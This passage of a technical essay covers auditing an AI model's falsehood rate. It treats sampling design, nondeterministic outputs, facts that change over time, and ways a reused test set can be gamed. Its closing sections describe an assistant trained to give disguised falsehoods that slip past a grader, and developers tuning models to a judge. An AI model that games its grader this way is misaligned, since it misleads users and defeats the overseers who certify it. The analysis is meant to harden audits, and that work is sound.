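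The hypothetical certifier uses the 583-answer plan, fixes the design effect at 2.4 in advance, and allows fewer errors if the measured design effect is higher.

### New queries or repeated answers

A certifier who can afford 600 answers could ask 600 queries once each or 200 queries three times each. For *n* queries with *K* answers each, the variance of the estimated error rate is

[variance between queries + (average variance within a query) / K] / n

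Results vary between questions because some are harder than others, and within a question because the assistant sometimes answers it correctly and sometimes doesn't. Repeating questions reduces only the variance within them. In an example of Miller's, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, so the variance is 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them. The estimated accuracy then has a 67% higher variance if 200 questions are asked three times each than if 600 questions are asked once.

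New queries are better than repeats whenever they cost no more. On a multiple-choice test, Messing found that asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget mainly on new questions. Repeats make sense when new queries are scarce, perhaps because someone must clear each one for privacy, or when the certifier wants to estimate the risk for one particular query, such as the question about a child's dose.

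Repeats also help when comparing two models on the same questions, because the difficulty of the questions largely cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a coding test with 164 questions. If the analysis ignores that both models answered the same questions, their scores must differ by about 11 percentage points to be significantly different. Comparing the models question by question and averaging repeated answers lowers this to 2–4 points. A certifier compares one assistant with a fixed limit, so the difficulty of the questions does not cancel out.

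An error margin based only on repeated attempts at the same problems can be much too small. OpenAI calculated 95% intervals for its capability tests of GPT-5.2 by resampling such attempts. It warned that these intervals reflect only the randomness between attempts and can be too narrow, especially for problems that the model nearly always or almost never solves. If a model gave the same answers every time, the interval would have zero width, even though a different set of problems could produce a different score.

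NIST's *New Report*, a summary of guidance that the American standards agency published in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the larger population they represent. A certifier needs the latter. NIST recommends considering mixed models, which estimate the variance between and within questions together. For example, language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, but on one set their results varied less when a question was repeated and more from question to question. Repeating questions would be less useful on that set.

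According to NIST, mixed models often give narrower intervals but require more assumptions about the data. The certifier can use a mixed model to plan the sample, but shouldn't let a certificate depend on one.

### Why the same query can get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to probabilities it calculates. A setting called **temperature** controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so the same query should get the same answer. But Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services still give varying answers at this setting.

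According to the lab, as quoted by Willison (2025), the main cause is the changing load on the servers. A server processes several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the computer adds numbers. The computer rounds as it adds, so a different order can give a slightly different result. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

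*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated the same prompts at temperature zero and found that about 24% of gpt-4o-mini's outputs were distinct, compared with about 9% for the smaller llama3.1-8b. Different wording doesn't always mean different accuracy. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on the same 43 tasks. The success rate was close to 96% each time, although the number of valid results changed on 10 of the tasks.

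Messing cites a study that found a larger effect, in which accuracy at temperature zero varied with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is worst in models that reason at length, because a small early difference can change all the reasoning that follows.

Developers can remove this randomness, but that slows the system by about 34% on average in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). A certifier doesn't need it removed, as long as it takes one answer to each randomly drawn query under the same conditions that users have.

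Lowering the temperature for the audit would be a mistake. Suppose the assistant names the wrong deadline in 40% of its answers to some question. At temperature zero it would almost always name the right one, so the audit would miss an error that users would still encounter.

The certifier also has to save every answer it checks, because outputs are random and it may never get the same one again. It should score only the first answer to each query, since a developer that could rerun queries and submit the best of several answers would make the assistant look more accurate than it is.

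### One model, several falsehood rates

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the small language model that Apple builds into its devices. Apple's technical report gives results for a specialized version that outside developers can't use, so the auditors could test only the general version that Apple offers to app developers. This version confidently invented answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises. Neither set of results shows how the other version performs. The auditors also didn't log the model's build or the operating system version, so it is unclear which update their figures describe.

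Pandey and colleagues then asked the same model each question five times and withheld the answer if the five disagreed too much. On 76 questions with false premises, confident inventions fell from 75% to 3%. This check gave the system a very different falsehood rate without changing the model, but it also made the system less useful, since it answered only 28% of a set of ordinary factual questions. Switching on Apple's more permissive mode barely changed the share of harmless summarizing requests the model refused, which stayed at about 18%.

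Instructions can matter just as much. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 questions about charts after removing the charts. The model answered anyway in 54% of cases under lenient format instructions and in 88.8% under strict ones, such as an instruction to output only an integer. Search tools also have a large effect, as GPT-5.2's results with and without browsing showed.

Many products also combine several models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, an automatic router sent each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, and smaller versions took over when users reached their usage limits. OpenAI kept training the router on users' behavior. Suppose the hypothetical assistant works this way, and 1.2% of the fast model's claims are false but only 0.4% of the slower model's. If each writes half of the claims, the overall rate is 0.8%. If the router starts giving the fast model 80% of the claims,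 the rate rises to 1.04%, which puts the assistant over the limit even though neither model has changed.

OpenAI didn't repeat its safety tests for gpt-5-thinking-pro, which uses more computing power per answer, because it considered the results for gpt-5-thinking strong proxies. That may be reasonable for a release decision, but a certificate should cover a reasoning setting only if the sample included answers produced with it.

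### Changes within one release

In the deployment simulation study, Williams and colleagues compared how much the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior varied within a release and between consecutive releases. At the median, the variation within a release was larger. The change between releases was larger only for the categories that varied most.

OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these releases, so the variation within a release doesn't come only from changes in what users asked. Some of it is probably sampling error, because the study had about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2's first seven weeks. That is fewer than 30,000 a week, so a misbehavior that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 answers would show up about three times a week. The variation is still a good reason not to assume that a model's falsehood rate stays stable as long as its name is the same, even though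 the study didn't cover honest mistakes.

Correlated errors also make a sample from a single day risky. The hypothetical certifier samples from four weeks of messages, but the average can mislead if the configuration changes partway through. Suppose the falsehood rate is 0.4% for three weeks, then a new system prompt raises it to 1.2%. The four-week average is 0.6%, so the assistant could easily pass even though the version now in use is over the limit. The certifier should sample only answers from the current configuration, or rerun all the old queries on it.

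### What to record, and when to draw a new sample

For each answer in the sample, the certifier needs a record of everything that could have changed it:

- the exact version of the model that wrote it, and of the router that chose the model
- the system prompt, and any user settings or saved memories that the model received
- the temperature, reasoning effort and limits on length
- the tools available, with the searches made and the pages returned
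- the serving software, type of chip and numerical precision
- the date, and the version of the app

The developer can keep the system prompt confidential by giving the certifier only a digital fingerprint of it. The certifier should also record the versions of the models that split and graded the answers.

A new model, system prompt, search tool, reasoning setting or routing rule requires a new sample. Proving that even a small edit to the prompt made little difference is harder than repeating the audit. Suppose the true rate is 0.5% both before and after the edit. To show with 95% confidence that the rate rose by no more than 0.2 percentage points, the certifier would need about 16,000 claims from each version, assuming separate samples and the same design effect, compared with 4,670 for a new audit. Even with that many claims, the test would succeed only about half the time.

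Some changes need less work. If the router's rules stay the same but one model starts handling more of the traffic, the certifier can reweight the results, provided it sampled each model's answers separately and has enough of them. The sample already covers ordinary changes in server load, but not a move to new chips or lower numerical precision. The certifier should treat such a move as a new configuration unless it has evidence that the falsehood rate stays below the limit.

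Developers may change prompts and tools too often for a full audit each time. They could group small changes into scheduled releases and have each release audited before the certificate covers it. They can release an urgent fix at once, but the certifier should suspend the certificate for the new configuration until it has checked a new sample.

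## Judging facts that change over time

A claim can be true when the assistant makes it and false by the time a fact-checker looks it up. The audit therefore needs a **truth date** for each claim, and should judge the claim by whether it was true at that time.

### Why a verdict can change

When a new check contradicts an earlier verdict or an answer key, the certifier has to find out why:

| What happened | Example | Truth date | Is the assistant at fault? |
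|---|---|---|---|
| The world changed | A minister left office | When the assistant answered | Only if the change was already public |
| The evidence changed | A journal retracted a study | When the assistant answered | Only if the retraction was already public |
| The label was always wrong | The answer key misdated a lighthouse | When the assistant answered, using the corrected label | Only if its answer conflicts with the corrected label |

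Information is "public" if someone could have found it, even if the assistant being audited could not. If a model without web search names last year's minister as the current one, the claim counts as false in the audit because it misleads the user.

Retracted studies are the hardest case. If an assistant recommends a supplement because of a trial that a journal retracts a month later, its claim that the supplement works may have been false all along. But nobody had reason to doubt the trial when the assistant answered, and the audit would never be final if later discoveries could change its verdicts. The certifier therefore ignores evidence published after the answer, which is the one exception to its rule of making no allowance for excusable mistakes. It can still publish how many verdicts the later evidence would have changed. The certifier does count evidence that existed at the time but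 was hard to find, and it accepts corrections to labels whether they help or hurt the assistant.

In tests about current affairs, most wrong reference answers were once correct. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, reviewed the apparent failures of two leading models on 144 questions with fast-changing answers. When the reference answer was at fault, the correct answer had changed in 76% of cases, and the source page no longer supported the reference answer in another 10%.

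*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) looked for outdated answers in five popular tests released between 2017 and 2023. One answer key still named China as the most populous country. In four of the tests, 24% to 37% of the time-sensitive answers no longer matched what an automated search found in July 2025. For the fifth, BoolQ, the figure was 64%. That is hard to believe, because BoolQ's answers are all yes or no, and most of the time-sensitive ones would have had to flip. The search was also wrong about one time in ten. Still, outdated keys can have a large effect on scores. In one test, GPT-4o-mini gave up-to-date answers to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, and these were marked wrong because the key was old.

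### An answer that is true when given and false when checked

On 2 November a user asks the hypothetical assistant who leads the council responsible for Orrin Island, and it names Ana Reyes. Reyes resigns on 6 November and Tom Okafor takes over the same day. On 12 November a fact-checker sees Okafor's name on the council's website and wrongly marks the claim false. It should be marked true, because Reyes was the leader when the user asked. If the assistant names Reyes to another user on 9 November, that claim is false, even though a page saved a week earlier would support it.

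Judging even a few claims against facts that have since changed can decide an audit. The certifier's 583 answers contain about 4,664 claims, and the plan allows 28 to be false. Suppose 140 of the claims concern facts that each have a one-in-twelve chance of changing before anyone checks them. About 12 true claims will then look false. An assistant with a falsehood rate of 0.5% would make about 23 false claims but appear to make about 35, and so fail.

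Financial facts change much faster than this. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept the wording of its finance questions fixed and used a program to look up the correct answers every day. Over three days in September 2026, 76 of 109 answers (70%) changed. On about 61% of the questions, an answer that was correct one day was wrong the next. Four answers were wrong on the second day and right again on the third, so a late check can also make a claim look true when it was false at the time it was made.

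### A procedure for dated verdicts

The certifier can avoid most of these mistakes with five steps:

1. Store the time of every answer, including the time zone.
2. Draw part of the sample each day, and archive the evidence that same day.
3. Judge each claim by what was public when the assistant gave the answer.
4. Check the claims most likely to change first, if possible within a day.
5. Report fast-changing claims as a separate group.

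If the certifier samples the same fraction of each day's messages, it gets about 21 answers a day. It can save the pages the assistant read, run its own search, and save those results too. If it drew the whole sample at the end of the four weeks, some answers would be almost a month old before anyone looked for evidence.

Archiving is worthwhile even for facts that never change, because the pages that state them may be edited. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) fetched web pages repeatedly over a week and estimated how long half of them took to change. The estimates were 3 hours for pages about fast-changing topics, 15 hours for medium ones, 16 days for slow ones and 22 days for "timeless" ones. Any edit to a page's main text counted, so the facts themselves change more slowly. The two longest estimates extrapolate beyond the week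 of observation.

Checking claims quickly is expensive because it requires staff to be available every day. In a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC of AI answers to news questions, journalists reported that a single answer could take several hours to check. The certifier can reserve the one-day deadline for fast-changing claims and check the others later, as long as the evidence for them is in the archive.

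Checkers also need a rule for words such as "latest". The latest trading session for a thinly traded share may have been several days ago, but some of the models Wang and colleagues tested reported a more recent day on which nobody had traded it. Similarly, an interest rate published in January can still be current in September.

The certifier needs to define the separate group in units of time, because researchers use "fast-changing" to mean different things. In *CRAG* (2024), a test of models that look up information, fast-changing answers change no more than daily. In FreshQA, as *HalluLens* (2025) describes it, they change within a year. The certifier might use a month as the cutoff. It should classify claims rather than questions, because an answer about a castle's history may also give today's opening hours.

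Replayed conversations have two dates, one for the original question and one for the new answer, so "Who won last night?" refers to a different match when it is replayed. The certifier should tell the assistant the actual date of the replay and judge the answer by that date. Logged answers don't have this problem because they were given when the question was asked.

### Systems with and without web search

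Web search can help with recent facts but doesn't make an assistant reliable. On Hu and colleagues' 144 questions, GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% correctly without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's search tool. It scored 36.1% with one outside search tool and 41.0% with another, both worse than with no search.

Finding the right page is often not the main difficulty. Of the GPT-5.4 failures that Hu and colleagues reviewed, 89% involved a mistake in using the evidence, while 28% involved a failure to find it (some involved both). They then gave a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, fixed sets of pages:

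| Pages given to the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only pages with the right answer | 70.8% |
| The same, plus outdated pages | 64.6% |
| The same, plus a natural mixture of misleading pages | 55.6% |

The mixture included recent pages about slightly different questions, such as an American record when the user wanted the world record, so an assistant that always trusts the newest page would still make mistakes. A checker therefore can't assume a claim is current just because the assistant cited a current page.

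An assistant without search can avoid many false claims by stating the date its claims apply to. If it writes "As of August 2025, the council leader was Ana Reyes, but I can't check who it is now", the checker judges whether Reyes was the leader in August 2025. The answer still counts against the usefulness floor, because the user asked who the leader is now. A general hedge, such as a warning at the end that "my information may be out of date", doesn't change how the checker judges the claims.

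An assistant's statement of its own cut-off date is another claim to check. Developers publish dates for many models, such as August 2025 for GPT-5.4 and January 2025 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Hu and colleagues found no published date for five of the 13 models they listed. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates a model's cut-off date from the point at which accuracy drops in its answers to 1,713 questions about news events from the previous five years.

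### Tests built for changing facts

*FreshLLMs* (2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions, many with answers that change. Its maintainers update the answers weekly, according to *OKBench* (2025), but the questions stay the same. Models can now answer many of them from memory. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) reports that, without internet access, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 74.3% of all FreshQA questions and 46.8% of the fast-changing ones.

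Newer tests replace their questions regularly, which also makes it harder for developers to train on them. Zhang and colleagues generate questions from recent news and plan to renew them every quarter. On 200 questions about events in November and December 2025, the best system, GPT-5.2 with OpenAI's own search, scored 90%. Without search, no model scored above 21.5%. But the test excludes questions whose answers might change, so it measures whether a model can find new facts, not whether it can detect outdated ones. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) plans a yearly renewal and will drop any question that most leading models can answer without the web. *OKBench* can generate about 2,000 news questions on demand.

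LiveSearch comes closer to what an auditor needs, because it keeps the same questions and updates their answers. Six recent models scored between 70.9% and 76.7% with ordinary web search. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored highest, Claude Opus 5 scored 76.2%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 74.5%. Daily tracking also found changes that don't show up in the averages. An older DeepSeek model got 57 of 85 questions right on both 14 and 16 September, but between those dates 11 of its correct answers became wrong and 11 wrong ones became correct.

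These scores can show which kinds of changing facts to sample heavily, but like other scores on difficult questions, they don't measure the falsehood rate in ordinary use.

### The EBU and BBC study of news answers

In the largest check of AI answers about the news, journalists judged the answers instead of using a fixed answer key. For EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions, drawn from real audience searches, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The assistants answered in 14 languages between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The 271 journalists who evaluated the 2,709 answers were told to judge each one by the facts on the day the assistant gave it.

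The report found at least one significant problem in 45% of the AI assistants' answers. The most common kind was poor sourcing (31%), and 20% had a significant problem with accuracy. The report calls outdated information "one of the most common issues" but doesn't give a percentage for it. In late May, for example, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that Francis was the pope, although he had died on 21 April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Copilot also used a 2006 BBC article to describe a bird flu vaccine trial as under way.

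The 45% can't be compared with the hypothetical assistant's 1% limit because it is a share of answers rather than claims, and it includes missing context and weak sourcing. It also rests on only 30 different questions. Excluding sourcing, the share of answers with significant problems ranged from 9% on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup to 48% on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, and was 47% on the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake.

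No successor study seems to have appeared. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a July news report, still uses the 2025 figures. When the assistants produced the answers behind those figures, the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o. The original report says the method relies too heavily on journalists to be repeated regularly at scale.

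### Setting an expiry date

A measured falsehood rate goes out of date even if the developer doesn't change the system. An assistant without search keeps giving answers that were true when its training ended, and its users start asking about events that happened afterwards. If the assistant can search, its answers depend on pages that other people edit or stop updating.

For an assistant without search, the certifier can make a rough forecast. Suppose the audit found 23 false claims in 4,664, a rate of 0.49%. After correcting for clustering, the upper confidence bound is about 0.85%. Suppose also that 3% of the assistant's claims concern facts that can change, and that 1% of those facts change each month. The falsehood rate then rises by about 0.03 percentage points a month, and

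months until expiry = (threshold − upper bound) / monthly rise = (1% − 0.85%) / 0.03% = 5

Using the measured rate of 0.49% instead of the upper bound would give 17 months, but would ignore the audit's sampling error. The certifier can estimate the monthly rise by rechecking a few hundred of the audit's true claims each month and counting those no longer true. This will probably underestimate the rise, because it leaves out questions about new events. An assistant with search may have no steady rise to forecast, so the certifier has to choose a maximum period, perhaps six months, and rely on follow-up samples.

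### Small follow-up samples

Suppose the certifier checks 400 new claims each month, each from a different answer. At a falsehood rate of 0.5%, it should find about two errors. A **control chart**, a tool from factory inspection, compares each month's count with a limit that the count would rarely reach by chance. The limit can be seven here, because if the assistant's rate were still 0.5%, the certifier would find seven or more errors in only 0.4% of months.

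| Month | False claims in 400 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Continue |
| 2 | 1 | Continue |
| 3 | 3 | Continue |
| 4 | 2 | Continue |
| 5 | 7 | Investigate |

After the alarm in month 5, the certifier looks for a common cause, such as an election that made many of the assistant's answers outdated, and draws a full new sample. The certificate should state in advance whether an alarm suspends it.

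The chart is good at catching large jumps but slow to detect small ones. If the falsehood rate triples to 1.5%, the chance of an alarm is 39% in any one month and 78% over three months. If it rises only to 1%, the chance is 11% a month. A cumulative chart, which carries any excess into the next month, would usually detect a small lasting rise sooner.

The monthly samples can also serve as the renewal audit for the 1% standard. Five months provide 2,000 claims, enough for the plan that requires 1,941 claims and allows 12 errors. The assistant in the table made 15 errors, so its certification would not be renewed. The severe standard still needs a full-sized audit because severe falsehoods are too rare to assess with samples of this size.

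## Why reused test sets stop measuring truthfulness

It is cheaper to reuse the last audit's queries than to draw new ones. But after a developer has seen its results on a set of queries, its score on them can improve without the assistant becoming more truthful. This can happen in four ways:

- the test's answers leak into the training data
- the developer tests many versions and keeps the one that scores best
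- the developer trains on questions similar to those in the test
- the developer trains the model to satisfy the grader, so that its answers become more convincing instead of more accurate

### Test answers in the training data

Suppose 1.5% of the hypothetical assistant's claims are false, and half of the audit's queries come from an earlier audit. If the developer has corrected all the assistant's answers to the old queries, the measured rate will average 0.75%. Under the 1,941-claim plan, the assistant would pass about 30% of the time. With entirely new queries, it would pass less than once in 1,000 audits.

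Leaks can also be accidental, because developers train on web pages that may contain test questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, looked for such leaks in GSM8k, a popular public test. They had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style. When people were shown one new problem among four old ones, they picked out the new one only 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. The drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to generate the text of the old problems, which suggests that these models had memorized some of the old problems.

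The leading models showed little or no drop. Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a drop, and its developer is unlikely to have kept test questions out of the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore think that strong models had learned enough arithmetic to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. This is less reassuring for a falsehood audit, because memorizing the date of one lighthouse doesn't help a model give the correct date for another.

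Zhang and colleagues kept their problems private and held back a few that they never sent to any developer's servers. If the problems they did send leaked, models should do better on those than on the ones they held back. This check works poorly when errors are rare, because telling two low failure rates apart takes thousands of prompts in each group.

### Choosing the best of many versions

Suppose a developer submits 14 versions of its assistant, each with a falsehood rate of exactly 1%. Each has a 5% chance of passing. If each version gets its own sample, the chance that at least one passes is

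1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%

The luckiest version will typically have about 12 errors in 1,941 claims, an apparent rate of 0.62%. If all 14 versions answer the same queries, their results tend to rise and fall together, and the chance that at least one passes is between 5% and 51%.

Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, has allowed this kind of selection. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 model versions there before releasing Llama 4. To see how much luck alone could change a score, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

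LMArena, which operates the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores have overlapping confidence intervals. They do, but a developer that publishes only its higher score benefits from this kind of chance variation. LMArena has a stronger objection about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena pointed out that such figures depend on how much the versions are assumed to differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive.

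Selection can also find a version that really is better, which is a legitimate reason to test several. New data can separate real improvement from luck. Under Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers may still test several versions before release, but the chosen version's score stays preliminary until enough people have voted after release.

A certifier can apply the same principle by drawing new queries for the official audit. The developer can then run as many practice audits as it likes. If it tests 14 versions that are all at the limit and submits the one that scored best, that version still has only a 5% chance of passing, because its luck in practice doesn't carry over to the new queries.

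If the certifier has to test all the versions itself, it can divide the 5% risk among them. For *k* versions and a threshold *t*, the zero-error plan then needs

n ≥ ln(0.05/k) / ln(1 − t)

With a 1% limit, a single version needs 299 claims, while each of 14 versions needs 561 and each of 100 needs 757. To give an assistant with a 0.5% falsehood rate about an 80% chance of passing, a single version needs 1,941 claims and each of 14 needs about 3,900.

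### What a developer can learn from its scores

Dividing the risk this way works if the developer chooses all its versions before seeing any results. A developer that uses each score to design the next version can make the test much less reliable.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how with an attack on machine-learning competitions. A participant has a list of yes-or-no questions, and the organizer keeps the answers secret but scores every submission. The participant doesn't need to know anything about the questions:

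1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score better than 50%.
3. For each question, give the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Each kept list is right slightly more often than chance on these questions, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. The final list gets a high score, but the method would be right only half the time on new questions.

With *n* questions and *k* submissions, this attack can inflate a score by an amount that grows like √(k/n). Picking the best of *k* versions chosen in advance inflates it by an amount that grows only like √(ln k / n). If submissions rise from 10 to 1,000, the potential inflation from the attack grows tenfold, while the inflation from simple selection grows only 1.7-fold.

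A well-meaning analyst can make the same mistake. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated analyst who had 10,000 training examples and another 10,000 in a **holdout**, a set kept aside for testing. Both sets were random noise, so no method could predict the labels better than chance. The analyst selected 500 variables that seemed to predict the labels in both sets, combined them, and tested the result on the same holdout. The measured accuracy was over 63%, although the true accuracy was 50%.

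An exact error count can reveal even more in an audit. A developer that knows the 583 queries could change one answer at a time and see whether the count falls. After at most 584 submissions, it would know which changes helped, but the assistant would be no better on other queries.

Most developers probably don't behave like this. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a real competition and found little overfitting. They suggest that reuse does little harm if participants check only whether a new version is clearly better than their previous best. But a certifier can't count on a developer that profits from passing to limit itself in this way.

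### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm, called **Thresholdout**, that lets people reuse a holdout safely by limiting how much each answer reveals. For a falsehood audit, the certifier would need a practice set, which the developer can study freely, and a secret holdout. It would also choose a tolerance *T* and a budget *B*. For each version of the assistant, the algorithm works as follows:

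1. Compute the falsehood rate on the practice set and on the holdout.
2. Add random noise to *T*, and compare the result with the difference between the two rates.
3. If the difference is smaller, report the practice rate. The developer learns only that the two rates are close.
4. If the difference is larger, report the holdout rate with some random noise added, and reduce *B* by 1.
5. Stop answering when *B* reaches zero.

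The developer can therefore test a huge number of versions, provided that few of them do much better or worse on the practice set than in general. Suppose it submits *m* versions. With probability at least 1 − β, every reported rate is within τ of the true rate until the budget runs out, if the holdout size *n* is at least

constant × [ln(m/β) / τ²] × min{B, √(B · ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

The budget can grow almost as fast as the square of the holdout size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) cites this limit when it proposes an alternative.

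A 1% limit requires an impractical number of claims. With 14 versions, a 5% risk, a tolerance of half a percentage point and a budget of 1, the formula gives about 225,000 claims before the constant is applied. With the settings from the proof, the number is more than 400 million. Dwork and colleagues say those settings aren't meant for direct use. The simpler settings in their experiment prevented overfitting, but they allowed the reported accuracy to be off by up to four percentage points, four times the hypothetical limit.

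Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. It publishes a new score only if that score beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one, so participants learn nothing from small, lucky improvements. In their simulations, the Ladder's scores stayed close to the true scores under attack, while an ordinary leaderboard's became badly biased. But the Ladder's guaranteed error shrinks only like the cube root of ln(kn)/n, where k is the number of versions tested and n is the number of claims. For 14 versions and 4,664 claims, that is about 13 percentage points, ignoring constants.

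A certifier can get a much more useful guarantee by revealing even less. If it keeps the queries secret, announces only "pass" or "fail", and stops at the first pass, the only possible history before the fourteenth attempt is thirteen fails. The developer could have decided in advance which version to submit after each fail, so its choices can't exploit anything peculiar to the sample. Dividing the 5% risk by 14 is then enough, even if all 14 versions answer the same queries. If the certifier instead announced an error count with 50 possible values, there would be about 10²² possible histories, and dividing by 14 would no longer be enough. The proofs for both the Ladder and one of Dwork and colleagues' other methods rely on counting histories in this way.

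For pass-or-fail feedback to work, the certifier has to run the assistant where the developer can't read the queries. The certifier also has to count attempts by developer rather than by account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the sample size the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

### How much harm reuse has done

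The best-known study of test reuse, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), found less overfitting than many people expected. The researchers built new versions of two image-recognition tests that had been in use for almost a decade. Models' accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new version of one test and 11 to 14 points lower on the other, but their ranking hardly changed.

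Newer models lost less accuracy on the new tests than older models did. If researchers had overfitted the old tests, the newer models should have lost the most, because their designers had more earlier results to learn from. The new samples were also too large for chance to explain the drop. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, and they could almost recover the original ImageNet scores by using only the easiest ones. A lower score on a new test therefore doesn't prove that anyone gamed the old one.

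Error rates changed a lot even though the ranking was stable. The best model on the smaller test, CIFAR-10, stayed in first place, but its accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, which means its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%.

The evidence that training on similar questions can raise a score is clearer for language models. Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures with different shares of Chatbot Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts resembling those on the site. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set graded by an AI model, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the live site.

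Developers can fairly train on questions similar to the audit's if the audit draws its queries from real use. A model trained on last month's medical questions may well give better answers to this month's patients. Such training is a problem when the test is so narrow that the model can learn its peculiarities.

The original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, had such peculiarities, though models did not necessarily exploit them. Several wrong options often meant much the same thing, so a test-taker could eliminate them without knowing the answer. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) calculated that simple rules could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the questions. In an actual run, the rules got about two-thirds right.

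In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer per question. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the original. If they had been exploiting patterns among the extra options, removing those options should have lowered their scores. Past scores were therefore probably not badly inflated, though a future model could still learn to exploit those patterns in the original version.

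The new version has a shortcut too. *Judging by the Cover*, a study from September 2026, found that 25% of the new version's true answers begin with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. A simple classifier that used six features of this kind, such as length and hedging, picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. When the researchers removed about 40% of the answer pairs to bring the classifier's accuracy close to chance, the ranking of 14 models stayed largely the same. That again suggests the shortcut had little effect on the models' ranking, but it doesn't show that their absolute scores were right.

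### Answers that convince the grader

New questions remove most of these problems, but they don't help if the developer has trained the assistant against the grader. Training then rewards whatever the grader accepts. Suppose the grader catches 90% of plain falsehoods but only 30% of disguised ones, such as an invented detail with a plausible source. Before this training, 1% of the assistant's claims are false, all of them plainly so. Afterwards 1.5% are false, and four in five of those are disguised:

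| | Claims that are false | Flagged by this grader | Flagged by a grader that catches 80% of disguised falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.0% | 0.90% | 0.90% |
| After training | 1.5% | 0.63% | 1.23% |

With the weaker grader, the assistant appears to improve by almost a third while its actual falsehood rate rises by half. Sampling new queries can't reveal this, because the grader misses the same kinds of falsehoods there too.

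Critics of standards like the one Evans and colleagues proposed argue more broadly that a standard meant to enforce truthfulness can enforce only credibility, which means avoiding statements that its checkers recognize as false. Developers will look for the easiest way to make a system credible, which may not be to make it truthful. If nearly everyone, including the checkers, is attached to a false belief, the checkers will pass an assistant that repeats it and mark wrong one that contradicts it. A ban on false statements may also lead to systems that mislead with true ones, and users who trust the certificate may be less alert to this.

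Better checking can narrow the gap between credibility and truth. In the table, the better grader flags more claims after the training than before, so the developer no longer gains by disguising falsehoods. Better checking helps most with claims such as polling dates, where a checker can consult an official record that the developer doesn't control. It helps less when no good record exists or when experts share a mistake, and it does little about misleading implications unless the checkers look for them.

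A developer may tune a model to a particular judge when a high score is valuable. The clearest public example comes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Meta acknowledged using a version of Llama 4 optimized for Chatbot Arena, and the version without this optimization did significantly worse. These voters weren't acting as fact-checkers, so the case doesn't show how easily a model could learn to fool people who are.

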